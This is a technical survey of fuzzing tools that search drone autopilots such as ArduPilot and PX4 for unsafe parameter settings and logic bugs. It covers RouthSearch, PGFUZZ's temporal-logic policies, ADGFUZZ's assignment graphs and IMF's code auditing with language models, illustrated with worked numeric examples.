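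The separate program is fast because it leaves out most of the control loop. It has no controller, motors or airframe, and it assumes calm air with no obstacles. It treats each setpoint it computes as the drone's actual state and computes the next one from there.

UAVConfigFuzzer therefore cannot detect a controller that fails to follow its setpoints. If an operator raised a gain too far, the drone in a full simulation would swing from side to side around its planned path. In the fast program, the drone follows the path perfectly whatever the gain, so every value gets the same score and the search has no basis for selecting the ones that cause oscillation. The simulator at the end can remove false alarms, but it could reveal the oscillation only if the search happened to select one of those values.

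The published accuracy figures do not address this problem. In 100 random missions, the mean position error was at most 6.92 cm along any axis, and the mean velocity error was at most 0.13 metres per second. These figures compare the program's setpoints with those PX4 logged in simulated flights. They show that the program reproduces PX4's planned path well, but they do not measure how closely the drone followed it.

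In another test, the scores correctly separated 14 abnormal flights from 36 normal ones. However, most of the parameters studied were limits on speed, acceleration and tilt, so this result provides little evidence about controller gains. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a disturbance to each new state to imitate wind. The disturbance would push the drone off its path, but the program would still lack the controller needed to bring it back.

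Their paper is a registered report, so the team submitted its plans for review before completing the evaluation. One planned experiment compares the guided search with purely random values. Until the team runs it, it is hard to tell how much of the tool's success comes from its scores and how much from the number of values it can test.

A compromise is to keep some of the physics. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (Sayom and Garcia, 2025) uses a small model that contains only the control logic and physical dynamics relevant to one safety property. In a demonstration, the model reproduced a known flaw in a drone control system with a fraction of the computation needed for full simulation. The model can reveal a controller fault only if its builders recognised that the controller mattered to the property.

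### RouthSearch: following the edge of the safe region

Controller gains, which UAVConfigFuzzer cannot assess, are the whole subject of RouthSearch. It looks for unsafe combinations of PID gains, starting from the stability condition in the previous section, which comes from the Routh-Hurwitz criterion:

(*k*ₚ + *a*₁)(*k*d + *a*₂) > *k*ᵢ.

If the proportional gain is fixed, the first factor is a constant. When that constant is 3, the highest stable integral gain is 3(*k*d + *a*₂). Plotted against derivative gain, this limit is a straight line with slope 3, with safe combinations below it and unsafe ones above.

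The constants *a*₁ and *a*₂ depend on the vehicle and the flight mode, and real boundaries can be jagged. RouthSearch therefore uses the criterion only as a guide to the shape of the boundary, and finds its actual position with simulated flights:

1. It fixes the proportional gain and starts at one corner of the grid formed by the other two gains.
2. If the flight is safe, it raises the integral gain one step at a time until a flight fails. If the flight is unsafe, it lowers the integral gain until a flight succeeds.
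3. It records the last safe value, moves one step along the derivative gain, and continues from the integral gain it has just found.
4. After crossing the grid, it repeats the process for the next proportional gain.

This takes fewer flights because each search starts close to the answer. With 100 steps per gain, testing every combination takes a million flights. Tracing a boundary that only rises would take at most about 200 flights per grid, 100 for steps along the derivative gain and 100 for increases in the integral gain, or 20,000 across all 100 grids. A jagged boundary takes more because the search has to move up and down repeatedly.

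RouthSearch decides whether a flight failed by checking the complete log against written rules for the flight mode. Checking only a short moving window of the log would be quicker but can miss the pattern of a long manoeuvre. In PX4's orbit mode, where the drone circles a point, the full-log check agreed with human judgement in 97.3% of cases and the moving-window check in 28.5%.

Wang, Dong and colleagues checked the results against their grid of tested gains. On average, 92.0% of the combinations that RouthSearch classified as unsafe were unsafe. It missed an average of 15.3% of unsafe combinations, but this rate varied widely between flight modes. It was 2.6% in ArduPilot's return mode and 31.2% in the zigzag mode. The team attributes the misses to the criterion, which establishes that a vehicle will eventually settle but not how soon. With some low gains, a stable drone approaches its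 target so slowly that it fails the mission.

The grid may also make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. When the team tested every combination in return mode, the share of missed cases rose from 2.6% to 6.7%.

The evaluation also compared RouthSearch with PGFUZZ, the policy-based fuzzer from Kim, Ozmen and colleagues. Both tools searched the same gains and used the same rules to judge a flight. In 48 hours, RouthSearch found an average of 3,853 unsafe combinations per flight mode and PGFUZZ found 449. Many of the 3,853 lie close together in the same unsafe region, so the figure measures how thoroughly RouthSearch mapped the region more than how many separate faults it found.

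The runs also exposed three faults in how the autopilots handle bad gains, two of which PGFUZZ never found. In one, ArduPilot's return mode starts landing only when the drone is close enough to home. Certain gains, all within the documented ranges, make the drone circle outside that distance, and because the software has no fallback, the drone never lands. This fault requires an unsuitable combination of gains, whereas a single low gain can cause the third fault. PGFUZZ found the third fault in two of its three runs but needed almost nine hours, compared with 1.5 minutes for RouthSearch.

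RouthSearch missed 93.1% of the unsafe combinations when its search method was replaced with a genetic algorithm. The rules for judging a flight return only "safe" or "unsafe", so a genetic algorithm cannot rank safe configurations by how close they are to failing. LGDFuzzer can use a genetic algorithm because its neural network produces a graded score.

RouthSearch assumes that safe and unsafe combinations form two continuous regions, with a boundary near the theoretical one. The grid tests support this for PID gains, except in the mixed zone along the boundary. An isolated unsafe value, such as the speed limit that UAVConfigFuzzer found, would violate the assumption. The method also covers only three gains at a time, for one flight mode, and every step still requires a simulated flight.

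### ConTest and Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function provides a graded measure of stability without a trained network. It assigns a number *V*(*x*) to each state *x* of a system, where *x* = 0 is the target, and it meets three conditions:

- *V*(0) = 0.
- *V*(*x*) is positive for every other state.
- *V* decreases at every step until the system reaches the target.

A rough analogy is the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the conditions hold for all states near the target, a vehicle that starts close enough will settle there.

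The example from the first section, in which a vehicle corrects its course once a second, has only one variable. If the distance to the target is *e* and the gain is *k*, the distance one second later is (1 − *k*)*e*. Let *V* = *e*². The change in *V* over one step is

(1 − *k*)²*e*² − *e*² = *k*(*k* − 2)*e*².

This is negative for every gain between 0 and 2, so the vehicle settles for all of them. From a starting distance of 10 metres, *V* develops as follows:

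| Time | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.5 | Gain 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 s | 25 | 25 | 225 |
| 2 s | 6.25 | 6.25 | 506.25 |

At a gain of 1.5, the vehicle overshoots its target every second, but *V* falls just as fast as at 0.5. At 2.5, *V* rises in the first second, which reveals the instability long before the vehicle is far from its target.

A drone has many state variables, so engineers often use a quadratic function, which combines squares and products of the variables. Carr, Martínez-García and colleagues constructed one for a drone controller generated by a search based on a large language model. They approximated the motion near hover with a matrix *A* that turns each state into the next, and solved *A*ᵀ*PA* − *P* = −*Q* for the matrix *P*. Their function, *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, falls by *x*ᵀ*Qx* at each step. In the one-variable example, *A* is 1 − *k* and *P* is 1.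 Their result applies only near hover, where the approximation is accurate. They made this check because a controller can follow its path closely in tests without being stable. For the same reason, oracles that measure only the distance from a setpoint should be treated with caution.

*ConTest* (2025) uses the Lyapunov functions of a control model both to detect bugs and to choose the next inputs to try. It found 253 input validation bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, 58 of them new. It guarantees effective bug-finding only if the errors in its model of the vehicle's motion are bounded.

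The one-variable example shows why a bound on the errors is needed. Suppose the gain is 0.5, so the model predicts that the distance will halve each second, but the real vehicle can end up as much as 1 metre from the predicted position. From 10 metres away, it will be at most 6 metres away one second later. *V* must therefore fall from 100 to 36 or less, and a rise would indicate a problem with the controller. From 1.5 metres away, the vehicle could end up 1.75 metres away, so *V* could rise even though the gain is good.

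If the real error could reach 6 metres, even the first conclusion would fail, because the vehicle might move from 10 metres away to 11. Model errors can grow when motors reach their limits or a drone tilts far from hover. A tester looking for unsafe parameters is likely to produce these conditions, so an error bound measured in gentle flight may not hold in the flights that matter most.

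## Logic bugs as violations of written policies

A vehicle can be stable and still do the wrong thing. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, who built the fuzzer PGFUZZ, give the example of a rule that a failsafe (an automatic emergency response, such as landing) must start when the engine is hotter than 100°C. The developers forget to convert the temperature from Fahrenheit before comparing it with 100, so the failsafe starts at 100°F, or about 38°C.

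Neither a conventional fuzzer nor RVFuzzer would report this fault, because the program keeps running and a drone that lands too early can still land smoothly. To recognise it, a tester has to know the temperature at which the failsafe should start.

A logic bug is code that violates a statement of correct behaviour, which Kim, Ozmen and colleagues call a policy. A memory error, by contrast, is wrong in any program, and a correct range check is enough to stop an unsafe setting.

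Unsafe settings and logic bugs can overlap. PX4 has a setting for how long to wait after losing GPS before a failsafe starts. While updating the failsafe code, developers removed the range check on this setting, so a bad value could stop the failsafe from starting in some situations. In simulation, the drone tried to hold its position with its inertial sensors alone and drifted as much as 70.5 metres along one axis. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues count this as a logic bug because they class the missing check as an error in implementing the failsafe.

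*PGPATCH* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on repairing logic bugs, analysed popular autopilots and found that most of the bugs were of this kind rather than memory errors.

### From English to temporal logic

PGFUZZ starts with policies that people write by hand. The team read the documentation and source code comments of ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, a third open-source autopilot. They wrote each requirement in English and then translated it into metric temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Its symbols include □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", and it can attach a time limit to either. The policy for PX4's GPS failsafe is:

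□{(*GPS loss* = on) → ◇[0, *d* + *k*] (*GPS failsafe* = on)}

Whenever the drone loses GPS, the failsafe must start within *d* + *k* seconds, where *d* is the delay set by the user and *k* allows for the time the software takes to reach the task. The team measured this extra time at less than a second and set *k* to twice that measurement to avoid false alarms.

Time limits also make policies testable. No finite test can show that a drone has broken the rule "eventually climb above 10 metres", because it might still climb later. If the rule adds "within five seconds", the tester knows the answer after five seconds.

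The documentation does not always give a limit. For example, the policy for ArduPilot's Brake mode requires a drone to stop, without specifying how quickly. PGFUZZ sets the limit by running 100 trials with random inputs and taking the longest stopping time, which was 12.7 seconds. This reduces false alarms, but the limit comes from the software under test. If a bug makes the drone brake too slowly, the slow stops raise the limit and PGFUZZ may not report them.

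The paper's main example concerns parachutes. As the team read ArduPilot's documentation, a parachute may open only if four conditions hold:

- The motors are armed, meaning that they are ready to spin.
- The drone is not in Flip or Acro mode, which are for acrobatic flying.
- The drone is not climbing.
- The drone is above a minimum altitude that the user has set.

Let *h* be the present altitude, *h*′ the altitude at the previous reading and *m* the minimum. The policy becomes:

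□{(*parachute* = on) → (*armed* = true) ∧ (*mode* ≠ Flip or Acro) ∧ (*h* ≤ *h*′) ∧ (*h* > *m*)}

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". "*Parachute* = on" has to refer to the moment of release. If it meant that the parachute was open, every successful landing would violate the policy, because an open parachute eventually carries the drone below the minimum altitude.

### Measuring the distance to a violation

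A formula like this is either true or false, which gives a search no sense of direction. PGFUZZ therefore converts it into numbers. It first restates the policy as something that must never happen: the parachute opens while at least one of the four conditions is broken. Each part of that statement gets a score, called a propositional distance, which is positive if the part is true and negative if it is false:

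- *P*₁ is 1 if the parachute opens and −1 if it does not.
- *P*₂ is 1 if the motors are not armed and −1 if they are.
- *P*₃ is 1 if the drone is in Flip or Acro mode and −1 if it is not.
- *P*₄ = (*h* − *h*′) / *h*, which is positive when the drone climbs.
- *P*₅ = (*m* − *h*) / *m*, which is positive when the drone is too low.

The global distance combines them:

*D* = −min{*P*₁, max(*P*₂, *P*₃, *P*₄, *P*₅)}

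The formula uses a maximum because one broken condition is enough for a violation, and a minimum because the parachute must also open. The minus sign makes *D* negative when the policy is violated.

Suppose the minimum altitude is 40 metres and two drones release their parachutes at 50 metres. Both have armed motors and are in an ordinary flight mode, but drone A is descending and drone B is climbing.

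| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Previous altitude | 52 m | 48 m |
| Present altitude | 50 m | 50 m |
| *P*₁ (parachute opens) | 1 | 1 |
| *P*₂ (not armed) | −1 | −1 |
| *P*₃ (acrobatic mode) | −1 | −1 |
| *P*₄ (climbing) | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| *P*₅ (too low) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Largest of *P*₂ to *P*₅ | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| *D* | 0.04 | −0.04 |

Drone A narrowly satisfies the policy and drone B violates it. The distances are scores rather than metres, since the same two-metre climb would count as 0.2 at an altitude of 10 metres.

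If the parachutes stayed closed, *P*₁ would be −1 and *D* would be 1 for both drones, however they moved. A search based only on *D* could not detect that climbing had brought drone B closer to a violation. PGFUZZ therefore uses *D* to detect violations and the separate scores to choose its next inputs.

### Choosing and changing the inputs

Most inputs are irrelevant to a given policy. ArduPilot 4.0.3 had 1,140 configuration parameters, 58 commands and 168 environmental factors. PGFUZZ cut these 1,366 inputs to 359 before testing, and each policy involves only some of those.

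PGFUZZ traces each parameter through the source code to find which physical quantities depend on it. One temperature parameter, for instance, is used to calculate altitude, so it could be relevant to the parachute policy. The code and the policies often use different names for the same quantity, so the team wrote a table of synonyms by hand to match them.

Source code does not show how wind or a throttle command moves a drone, so PGFUZZ measures these effects in the simulator. It compares the standard deviation of a quantity without the input, *σ*₀, with its standard deviation when the input is present, *σ*. The input counts as relevant if

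|*σ*₀ − *σ*| > *σ*₀.

If altitude normally has a standard deviation (*σ*₀) of 0.2 metres and a command raises it to 0.7, the difference is 0.5, which exceeds *σ*₀, so the command passes. An input must therefore more than double the normal standard deviation to pass. An input that makes the altitude steadier can never pass, because the difference cannot exceed *σ*₀. PGFUZZ also looks for inputs that work only after another input, such as a parachute command that does nothing until the user has enabled the parachute.

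The search itself is simple:

1. PGFUZZ picks a relevant input at random, gives it a random value and sends it to the simulated vehicle.
2. It smooths the readings, so that it does not mistake the effect of a gust for the effect of the input, and recalculates the distances.
3. If a propositional distance has risen, it stores the value and uses it again whenever it picks the same input.
4. If *D* is negative, it reports a violation. Otherwise it continues until it has tried 1,000 inputs or spent two hours on the policy.
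5. After a violation, it removes inputs one at a time and repeats the flight, to find which of them were necessary.

### What PGFUZZ found

The team wrote 56 policies and tested each autopilot for 48 hours using simulated quadcopters. They report 156 previously unknown bugs, which violated 14 policies.

| | ArduPilot 4.0.3 | PX4 1.9 | Paparazzi 5.16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 30 | 21 | 5 | 56 |
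| Bugs | 103 | 36 | 17 | 156 |
| Software crashes | 82 | 8 | 0 | 90 |
| Vehicle hits the ground | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Unstable attitude | 4 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| Other unexpected behaviour | 11 | 6 | 4 | 21 |

Of the 156 bugs, 90 were software crashes, all of which violated a policy that the vehicle must keep sending "heartbeat" messages to the ground station. This policy is effectively a crash detector, not a documented rule about flying, and it does not appear in the paper's list of 56 policies. The policies in that list account for the other 66 bugs.

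Kim, Ozmen and colleagues sort the bugs by type into 90 memory safety bugs, 35 input validation bugs and 31 logic bugs. These totals do not quite fit their breakdown by policy, in which 13 of the logic bugs are software crashes. That breakdown would leave 18 logic bugs in which the program kept running and raise the number of input validation bugs without a crash from 35 to 48.

Eighteen is far fewer than 156, but RVFuzzer would probably have missed many of the 18. When a failsafe does not start, the vehicle may stay stable and on course at first. Correct behaviour can also depend on the flight mode. A vertical speed of 3 metres per second is normal in many flights but wrong in altitude-hold mode, so a fixed speed limit would either miss the fault or raise false alarms in other modes.

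To compare the tools, the team asked RVFuzzer's developers how many of the 156 bugs it could find, and they said 28. Some of the others needed commands or environmental changes that RVFuzzer does not generate. Its binary search could also miss bugs, such as one involving a parameter that was safe at its default and at zero but could crash the drone at a very small value in between.

The paper's conclusion that only PGFUZZ can find the remaining 128 bugs is too strong. Its own comparison lists conventional fuzzers as able to detect software crashes, which make up most of the total.

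The comparison with random inputs is a better test of the method. Random choices from the full set of inputs found 36 bugs, and random choices from the reduced set found 63. All of these were floating-point exceptions, a kind of software crash, so the distances seem to have been necessary for finding the other kinds of bug. However, reducing the inputs made the full method miss 21 crashes, which were found by fuzzing the discarded inputs.

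The approach also works beyond autopilots. *RoboFuzz* describes a fuzzer with rules for the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework, and for four robotic systems compatible with it. The fuzzer found 30 new bugs, and developers acknowledged 25 of them.

### The work of writing policies

Finding and translating the policies took 13.4 hours, or about 14 minutes per policy. Other manual tasks, such as the synonym tables, brought the total to 23.4 hours. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues argue that this is not a great burden for developers or experienced users, and that later autopilots take less time because they share flight modes and vocabulary with earlier ones. PX4 took 6.3 hours in total, compared with 13.5 for ArduPilot. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, which uses language models to look for logic bugs in source code, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the task time-consuming and error-prone.

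The hours are modest, but the published formulas support the complaint about errors. One ArduPilot policy requires the GPS failsafe to start when the vehicle detects fewer than four satellites. The printed formula reverses this:

□{(*GPS failsafe* = on) → (*satellites* < 4)}

A drone with three satellites and no failsafe violates the English policy but satisfies the formula. Another formula limits speed, although its English policy limits acceleration. These may be misprints that aren't in the software, but the same mistakes in a policy the software uses would make PGFUZZ miss real bugs or report false ones.

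The Fahrenheit example has a similar trap. The paper translates the rule as

□{(*temperature* > 100°C) → (*failsafe* = on)}.

Suppose the faulty software starts the failsafe at 50°C. The formula does not restrict the failsafe below 100°C, so it still holds. At 110°C the failsafe is on, as required, so the formula holds there too. PGFUZZ could not detect the bug with this policy alone. It would also need the reverse rule, that the failsafe may start only above 100°C, but that rule would be wrong if anything else could trigger the same failsafe.

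One response is to use plain English instead of formulas for part of the work. In *SAFLITE*, Zhu, Skapars and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, now an older language model, a policy and the vehicle's current state, and asked it to score how likely each input was to cause a violation. They tested it on only eight known cases, because most entries in PGFUZZ's public bug list lacked details of the vehicle's state or the policy. The model put the input that caused the violation in its top category six times and in the middle category twice. This was easier than a real search, because the model was given the vehicle's state at the time of the bug.

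When searching for violations of PX4's policy on holding position, PGFUZZ needed 269 rounds without the model and 126 with it. The model reduces the number of test flights needed, but a person still has to find the policy and state it correctly.

### Whether the documentation states what matters

PGFUZZ found that when a pilot released the parachute manually, ArduPilot checked the minimum altitude but not the other three conditions for release. One simulated drone released its parachute during an acrobatic manoeuvre, lost control of its pitch and crashed.

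In the current version of ArduPilot's *Parachute* page, however, the conditions about climbing and acrobatic modes are listed under automatic release, when the software detects that the drone is falling out of control. For manual release from a drone, the page lists armed motors and sufficient altitude as conditions, then refers to the next section for requirements without making clear which ones apply. If only the two explicit conditions count, the missing motor check is a bug, but the missing checks for climbing and acrobatic modes are not. ArduPilot's developers had not replied to the team's report when the paper appeared.

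A policy for one autopilot also may not apply to another. Zhu and colleagues report a PX4 bug in which a parachute opened in Acro mode, violating a rule that matches ArduPilot's. But PX4's documentation describes parachute release as part of flight termination, an emergency action that can follow when the drone tilts too far. PX4's design may therefore not include a ban on releasing the parachute in Acro mode.

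Some requirements are missing from the documentation. Paparazzi's documentation did not properly explain how the autopilot should behave, so Kim, Ozmen and colleagues relied on comments in the code and derived only five policies. All 17 bugs they found in Paparazzi came from parameter ranges that were too wide, and none was a logic bug. Five policies offer little chance of finding logic bugs, so this result is weak evidence that Paparazzi has few of them. ArduPilot has better documentation, although *RESAM* (2022), a study of drone failures, found that its guidance on recognising failures often lacked detail.

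A clearly written policy can still omit a detail needed for testing. One policy requires a drone to maintain its altitude when the throttle stick is in the middle. The policy's formula requires the current altitude to equal the previous one, so a tester has to add a tolerance.

Documentation can also be wrong. *DocPrism* (2025), which covers ordinary software in several programming languages, reports contradictions between code and documentation in at least 11% of the documented functions examined. Zhou and colleagues found that PX4's user guide often gives different parameter limits from the code. In such cases, PGFUZZ can show that the software violates the policy, but a person has to decide whether to correct the software or the policy. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues also reconciled conflicting policies before testing, and they include that work in their 13.4 hours.

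PGFUZZ treats a documented parameter range as a requirement for the software, but developers may treat it as an instruction to the user. Developers acknowledged 106 of the 156 bugs, but ArduPilot's developers did not plan to fix 71 of these, all crashes caused by parameter values outside the documented ranges. They said that users were responsible for choosing valid values, and that checking every parameter could take up too much of a flight controller's limited memory.

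Kim, Ozmen and colleagues address missing policies by letting users add any requirement they can express in the logic, and they propose further research on discovering more complex ones. Letting users add requirements helps only with those that somebody has thought of. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that many faults lie in control formulas whose correct behaviour nobody has documented. They report that ADGFUZZ, which starts from assignments in the source code, found 79 bugs that PGFUZZ missed.

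## Logic bugs inferred from source code

A tester has to start from the code to find a fault that no document describes, but the code doesn't show what the software should do. Two tools from 2026 handle this differently. ADGFUZZ, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, looks for calculations where mistakes are likely, varies the inputs that could affect them, and checks for obvious failures such as a crash. IMF (Impossible Mission Finder), by Liang and colleagues, uses language models to read the code, suggest where it departs from its purpose, and test each suggestion in a simulator.

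### Formulas that become assignments

Programmers implement an autopilot's many physical formulas as assignments, statements that compute a value and store it in a variable. The translation is rarely exact. For example, a PID controller in theory integrates its error continuously, but the code adds the error times a short time step to a running total. The talk slides by Wang and colleagues list such approximations, and the helper variables they require, as places where code can depart from the formula. The team calls the resulting faults assignment statement bugs and attributes more than a quarter of the semantic and logic defects in ten years of ArduPilot issues to them.

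The repaired waypoint bug from the first section, in which a virtual target moved on while wind held the drone back, is one of these. The faulty statement calculated how fast the target should advance, as a fraction *s* of its normal rate:

*s* = 0.05 + (*v* − *k* × *e*) / *u*, limited to values between 0.1 and 1

Here *v* is the drone's speed along the route, *e* is its distance behind the target, *k* is the gain of the position controller and *u* is the target's speed. Suppose *u* is 10 metres per second and *k* is 1. If the drone keeps up, *v* is 10 and *e* is 0, so the formula gives 1.05 and the limit reduces it to 1. If wind holds the drone still 10 metres behind the target, the formula gives 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 and the limit raises it to 0.1, so the target keeps moving at about 1 metre per second. After five minutes, the target has moved 300 metres and may have passed the waypoint, even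 though the drone has not moved.

The limit of 0.1 kept the target from stalling in normal flight. The error caused a problem several statements later, where the software used the target's progress to decide whether the drone had reached the waypoint.

### From a calculation to the inputs that affect it

ADGFUZZ represents such a chain as an assignment dependency graph. It builds the graph one function at a time:

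1. It keeps only the statements that assign a value.
2. It takes the last assigned variable as the root of the graph.
3. It finds the earlier statements that set this variable, and links the root to the variables they use.
4. It repeats the last step for every linked variable that has an earlier assignment of its own.

The leaves are variables without an earlier assignment, and the variables between them and the root are intermediate variables. In the waypoint example, the root is `s_finished`, which records whether the target has arrived. The fraction *s* is an intermediate variable. The leaves include the waypoint's radius, the controller gain and an acceleration limit.

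The leaves are variables inside the program, but a tester can change only the program's inputs. Tracing every connection between these variables and the inputs would be difficult, so ADGFUZZ splits their names at the underscores and looks for shared terms. For example, the variable `_wp_radius_cm` shares "radius" with `WPNAV_RADIUS`, the parameter that sets how close the vehicle must come to a waypoint.

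Two tables extend the matching. The first, written by hand, lists synonyms and abbreviations, such as "velocity", "vel" and "speed". The second lists physical quantities that affect each other, and a language model extracted candidates for it from comments in the source code. For example, a drone of mass *m* that leans at an angle *θ* with thrust *T* accelerates sideways at *T* sin *θ* / *m*, or roughly *Tθ*/*m* for small angles, so a variable about acceleration should also match inputs about angles. The inputs that match a graph's leaves form its matched input set, which ADGFUZZ tests together.

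Matching by name is unreliable, as Wang and colleagues' own example shows. In the waypoint graph's leaf `curr_target_vel`, "curr" is short for "current", meaning "present", but ADGFUZZ matches it to parameters for the battery's electrical current. In the same set, "track" matches commands that make a camera track an object, and "radius" matches the size of the area the vehicle must stay inside.

Two authors checked 150 randomly chosen graphs and judged 131 of the matched sets (87%) accurate. In 14 of the other 19, the variable names were too vague to mean anything. However, they counted a set as accurate if it contained inputs that the names reasonably suggested, even if it also contained others, so a set with both the waypoint radius and the battery current could pass.

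Extra inputs waste test flights, but missing ones can hide bugs, and the method does better at avoiding omissions. Although 17% of ArduPilot's variables matched no input, the sets together contained 5,005 of its 5,006 inputs. Because the matching excludes almost nothing, its benefit must come from grouping inputs that belong together and choosing which groups to test first.

### The entropy score

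ADGFUZZ chooses among the sets with a score based on the graph and the names:

*E* = log₂(*N* + 1) + log₂(1 + Σ *M*(*v*))

*N* is the number of intermediate variables, and the sum covers all leaves *v*. The value *M*(*v*) measures how specific a leaf's name is. For a name with *k* matching terms,

*M*(*v*) = 1/*T*₁ + 2/*T*₂ + … + *k*/*T*ₖ,

where *T*ᵢ is the number of inputs that *i* of the terms match. A term that matches two inputs thus adds far more than one that matches fifty.

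Suppose one graph has three intermediate variables and two leaves, and each leaf has a single term that matches two inputs. The first part of the score is log₂ 4 = 2. Each leaf contributes 1/2, so the second part is log₂(1 + 1) = 1, and the total is 3. Another graph has one intermediate variable and one leaf, whose only term matches fifty inputs. Its score is log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.02, or about 1.03. ADGFUZZ selects each set with probability proportional to its score, so if these were the only two, it would pick the first graph's set about 74% of the time.

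Wang and colleagues call the score entropy, after Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, but it counts variables and matching names instead of using the probabilities of different outcomes. It is in effect a rule of thumb that favours long calculations with distinctive variable names. The team justifies favouring long calculations by arguing that memory on a flight controller is scarce, so developers would not add intermediate variables without a reason.

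After selecting a set, ADGFUZZ starts a fresh simulated vehicle on a mission with a takeoff and several turns. It then runs between 50 and 500 test cases, each assigning values to randomly selected inputs from the set. If the documentation gives a valid range for an input, ADGFUZZ chooses values from that range. Each round lowers the set's score so that other sets are also selected.

### Three general oracles

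Since ADGFUZZ has no description of what a calculation should achieve, it looks for three symptoms that are nearly always bad:

- A vehicle in the air falls to the ground.
- A vehicle on its way to a waypoint moves further from it for several seconds, for example seven.
- The vehicle sends no heartbeat message for two seconds, which suggests that the software has crashed.

The second oracle would detect the waypoint bug if the wind blew the drone backwards. If the wind only held the drone in place, ADGFUZZ could miss the bug because the distance to the waypoint would not grow. None of the three oracles compares the autopilot's record of completed waypoints with the vehicle's true position. An error in the direction of travel can stay hidden until the vehicle passes its waypoint, which is why the test missions contain so many turns.

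General oracles also report correct behaviour. A command to land brings a drone to the ground, and changing a vehicle's identity number can cut its link to the ground station, which looks like a software crash. One author removed such cases by hand. The distinction between correct behaviour and a bug is not obvious. The team excluded a case where a drone could not hold its route in strong wind because a command had slowed it down, but counted it as a bug when a drone could not complete its turns in strong wind because its lean limit was too tight.

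### What ADGFUZZ found

Wang and colleagues ran ADGFUZZ for 24 hours on each of ArduPilot's versions for multirotors, fixed-wing aircraft and rovers. They report 87 bugs, 78 of them new, counting bugs that occurred in several versions only once. Of the 87, 26 made the vehicle fall to the ground, 15 made it leave its route, and 46 crashed the software.

One of the route failures closely resembles the waypoint bug. A speed gain had no effective upper limit, so a rover could drive at 20 metres per second instead of 5. The software estimated the rover's progress largely from elapsed time and planned speed, and marked waypoints as reached while the rover was far from them.

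Of the 87 bugs, 46 are software crashes, which a conventional fuzzer could also detect, and many of these depend on settings that exist only in the simulator. The other 41, which made a vehicle fall or stray, are the stronger part of the result. The team reproduced 45 of the 87 bugs on real vehicles. According to its list, these include 30 of the 41 physical failures but only 15 of the 46 software crashes.

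To measure what each part of the method contributes, the team also ran versions without it:

| Version | Copter | Plane | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 34 | 31 | 25 |
| Matched sets in random order | 42 | 38 | 33 |
| Score from intermediate variables only | 47 | 42 | 33 |
| Score from variable names only | 55 | 49 | 38 |
| Full method | 60 | 54 | 42 |

Random inputs alone found more than half as many bugs as the full method, though most were software crashes. Grouping the inputs added seven or eight bugs per vehicle. The score added another 18 for Copter, 16 for Plane and 9 for Rover. The half of the score based on names contributed more than the half based on intermediate variables, so names seem to help despite the mismatches. Fuzzing involves a lot of chance and the table gives a single count for each version, so small differences may not mean much.

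The benefit of testing inputs together is less clear. According to the paper, 77 of the 87 bugs need only one input, but it also lists 11 that need two and one that needs three, which adds up to 89. The PX4 results are better evidence, since 13 of the 35 bugs ADGFUZZ found there need two to four inputs. Adapting the tool to PX4 took about eight hours, partly because the two autopilots use similar names. ADGFUZZ would not work on a project with uninformative variable names or private source code.

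### One value, two modules

ADGFUZZ's graphs stop at function boundaries. The waypoint bug happens to lie within a single function, but Liang and colleagues describe a flaw in PX4 that spans more than one. It involves the home position, which is normally where the vehicle took off, though an operator can change it during a flight. A mission can give a waypoint's altitude relative to home.

Suppose home is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home. PX4 computes a setpoint at 150 metres and publishes it for the controllers. While the drone is on its way, the operator changes the altitude of home to 120 metres. Two parts of the software now disagree:

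- The controllers still follow the published setpoint, so the drone flies to 150 metres.
- The check for whether the drone has reached the waypoint reads the new home altitude, so it expects the drone at 170 metres.

The drone arrives at 150 metres, but the check puts it 20 metres too low, so PX4 does not register the waypoint as reached. PX4 corrects the setpoint only when the mission changes or the drone reaches its waypoint. The mission has not changed, and PX4 cannot register the waypoint as reached until it corrects the setpoint. The drone therefore stays near the waypoint and never starts the rest of the mission.

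Each half of this code is reasonable by itself, but one half refreshes its copy of a value and the other does not, a flaw programmers call inconsistent state. None of ADGFUZZ's three oracles would detect it, because the drone keeps flying, stays near its waypoint and continues to send heartbeats. A similar stall could occur when a multirotor could not reach the heading a waypoint required. PX4's release notes describe a change that makes the drone continue after a timeout instead of hovering indefinitely, but this change applies to headings and would not resolve a disagreement about altitude.

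### Code slices for a language model

A language model could in principle notice the mismatch by reading the code, but PX4 and ArduPilot each have more than six million lines. Liang and colleagues tested four models on the home-altitude flaw. Given the complete source files for the two relevant parts of PX4, all four models missed the flaw and instead reported simpler problems such as integer overflow. Given only the relevant pieces of code, GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three attempts, while the smaller models sometimes noticed part of it.

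This test covers one flaw, and the people who selected the code knew where it was. In practice, a tool has to choose the code before anyone knows where the flaw is. IMF does this by computing a forward slice for each MAVLink command, which contains the code the command can affect, from the function that receives it to the functions that later use the result.

Ordinary program analysis can fail to follow a value from one PX4 module to another, because one module publishes the value under a topic name and others subscribe to that name, without any direct call between them. When IMF reaches a point where a module publishes a value, it continues from every module that subscribes to the same topic. It also keeps a list of equivalent names, because the same command can have different names in different modules.

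IMF stores the slices in a database, where a language model called the auditor can retrieve them. The auditor can also look up which variables two commands both affect, which helps it find flaws that appear only when both commands act on the same state. If a slice is not enough, the auditor can search the rest of the code as a programmer would. It then proposes a hypothesis about what could go wrong.

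To test the value of slices, the team ran the auditor with and without them on five groups of commands already involved in reported bugs. On PX4, the auditor proposed 28 flaws with slices and 17 without. On ArduPilot, it proposed 23 with slices and 22 without. The team attributes the difference to how the two systems pass commands. ArduPilot mostly uses direct function calls, which a model can follow by reading files, while PX4 uses topics, which hide the connections.

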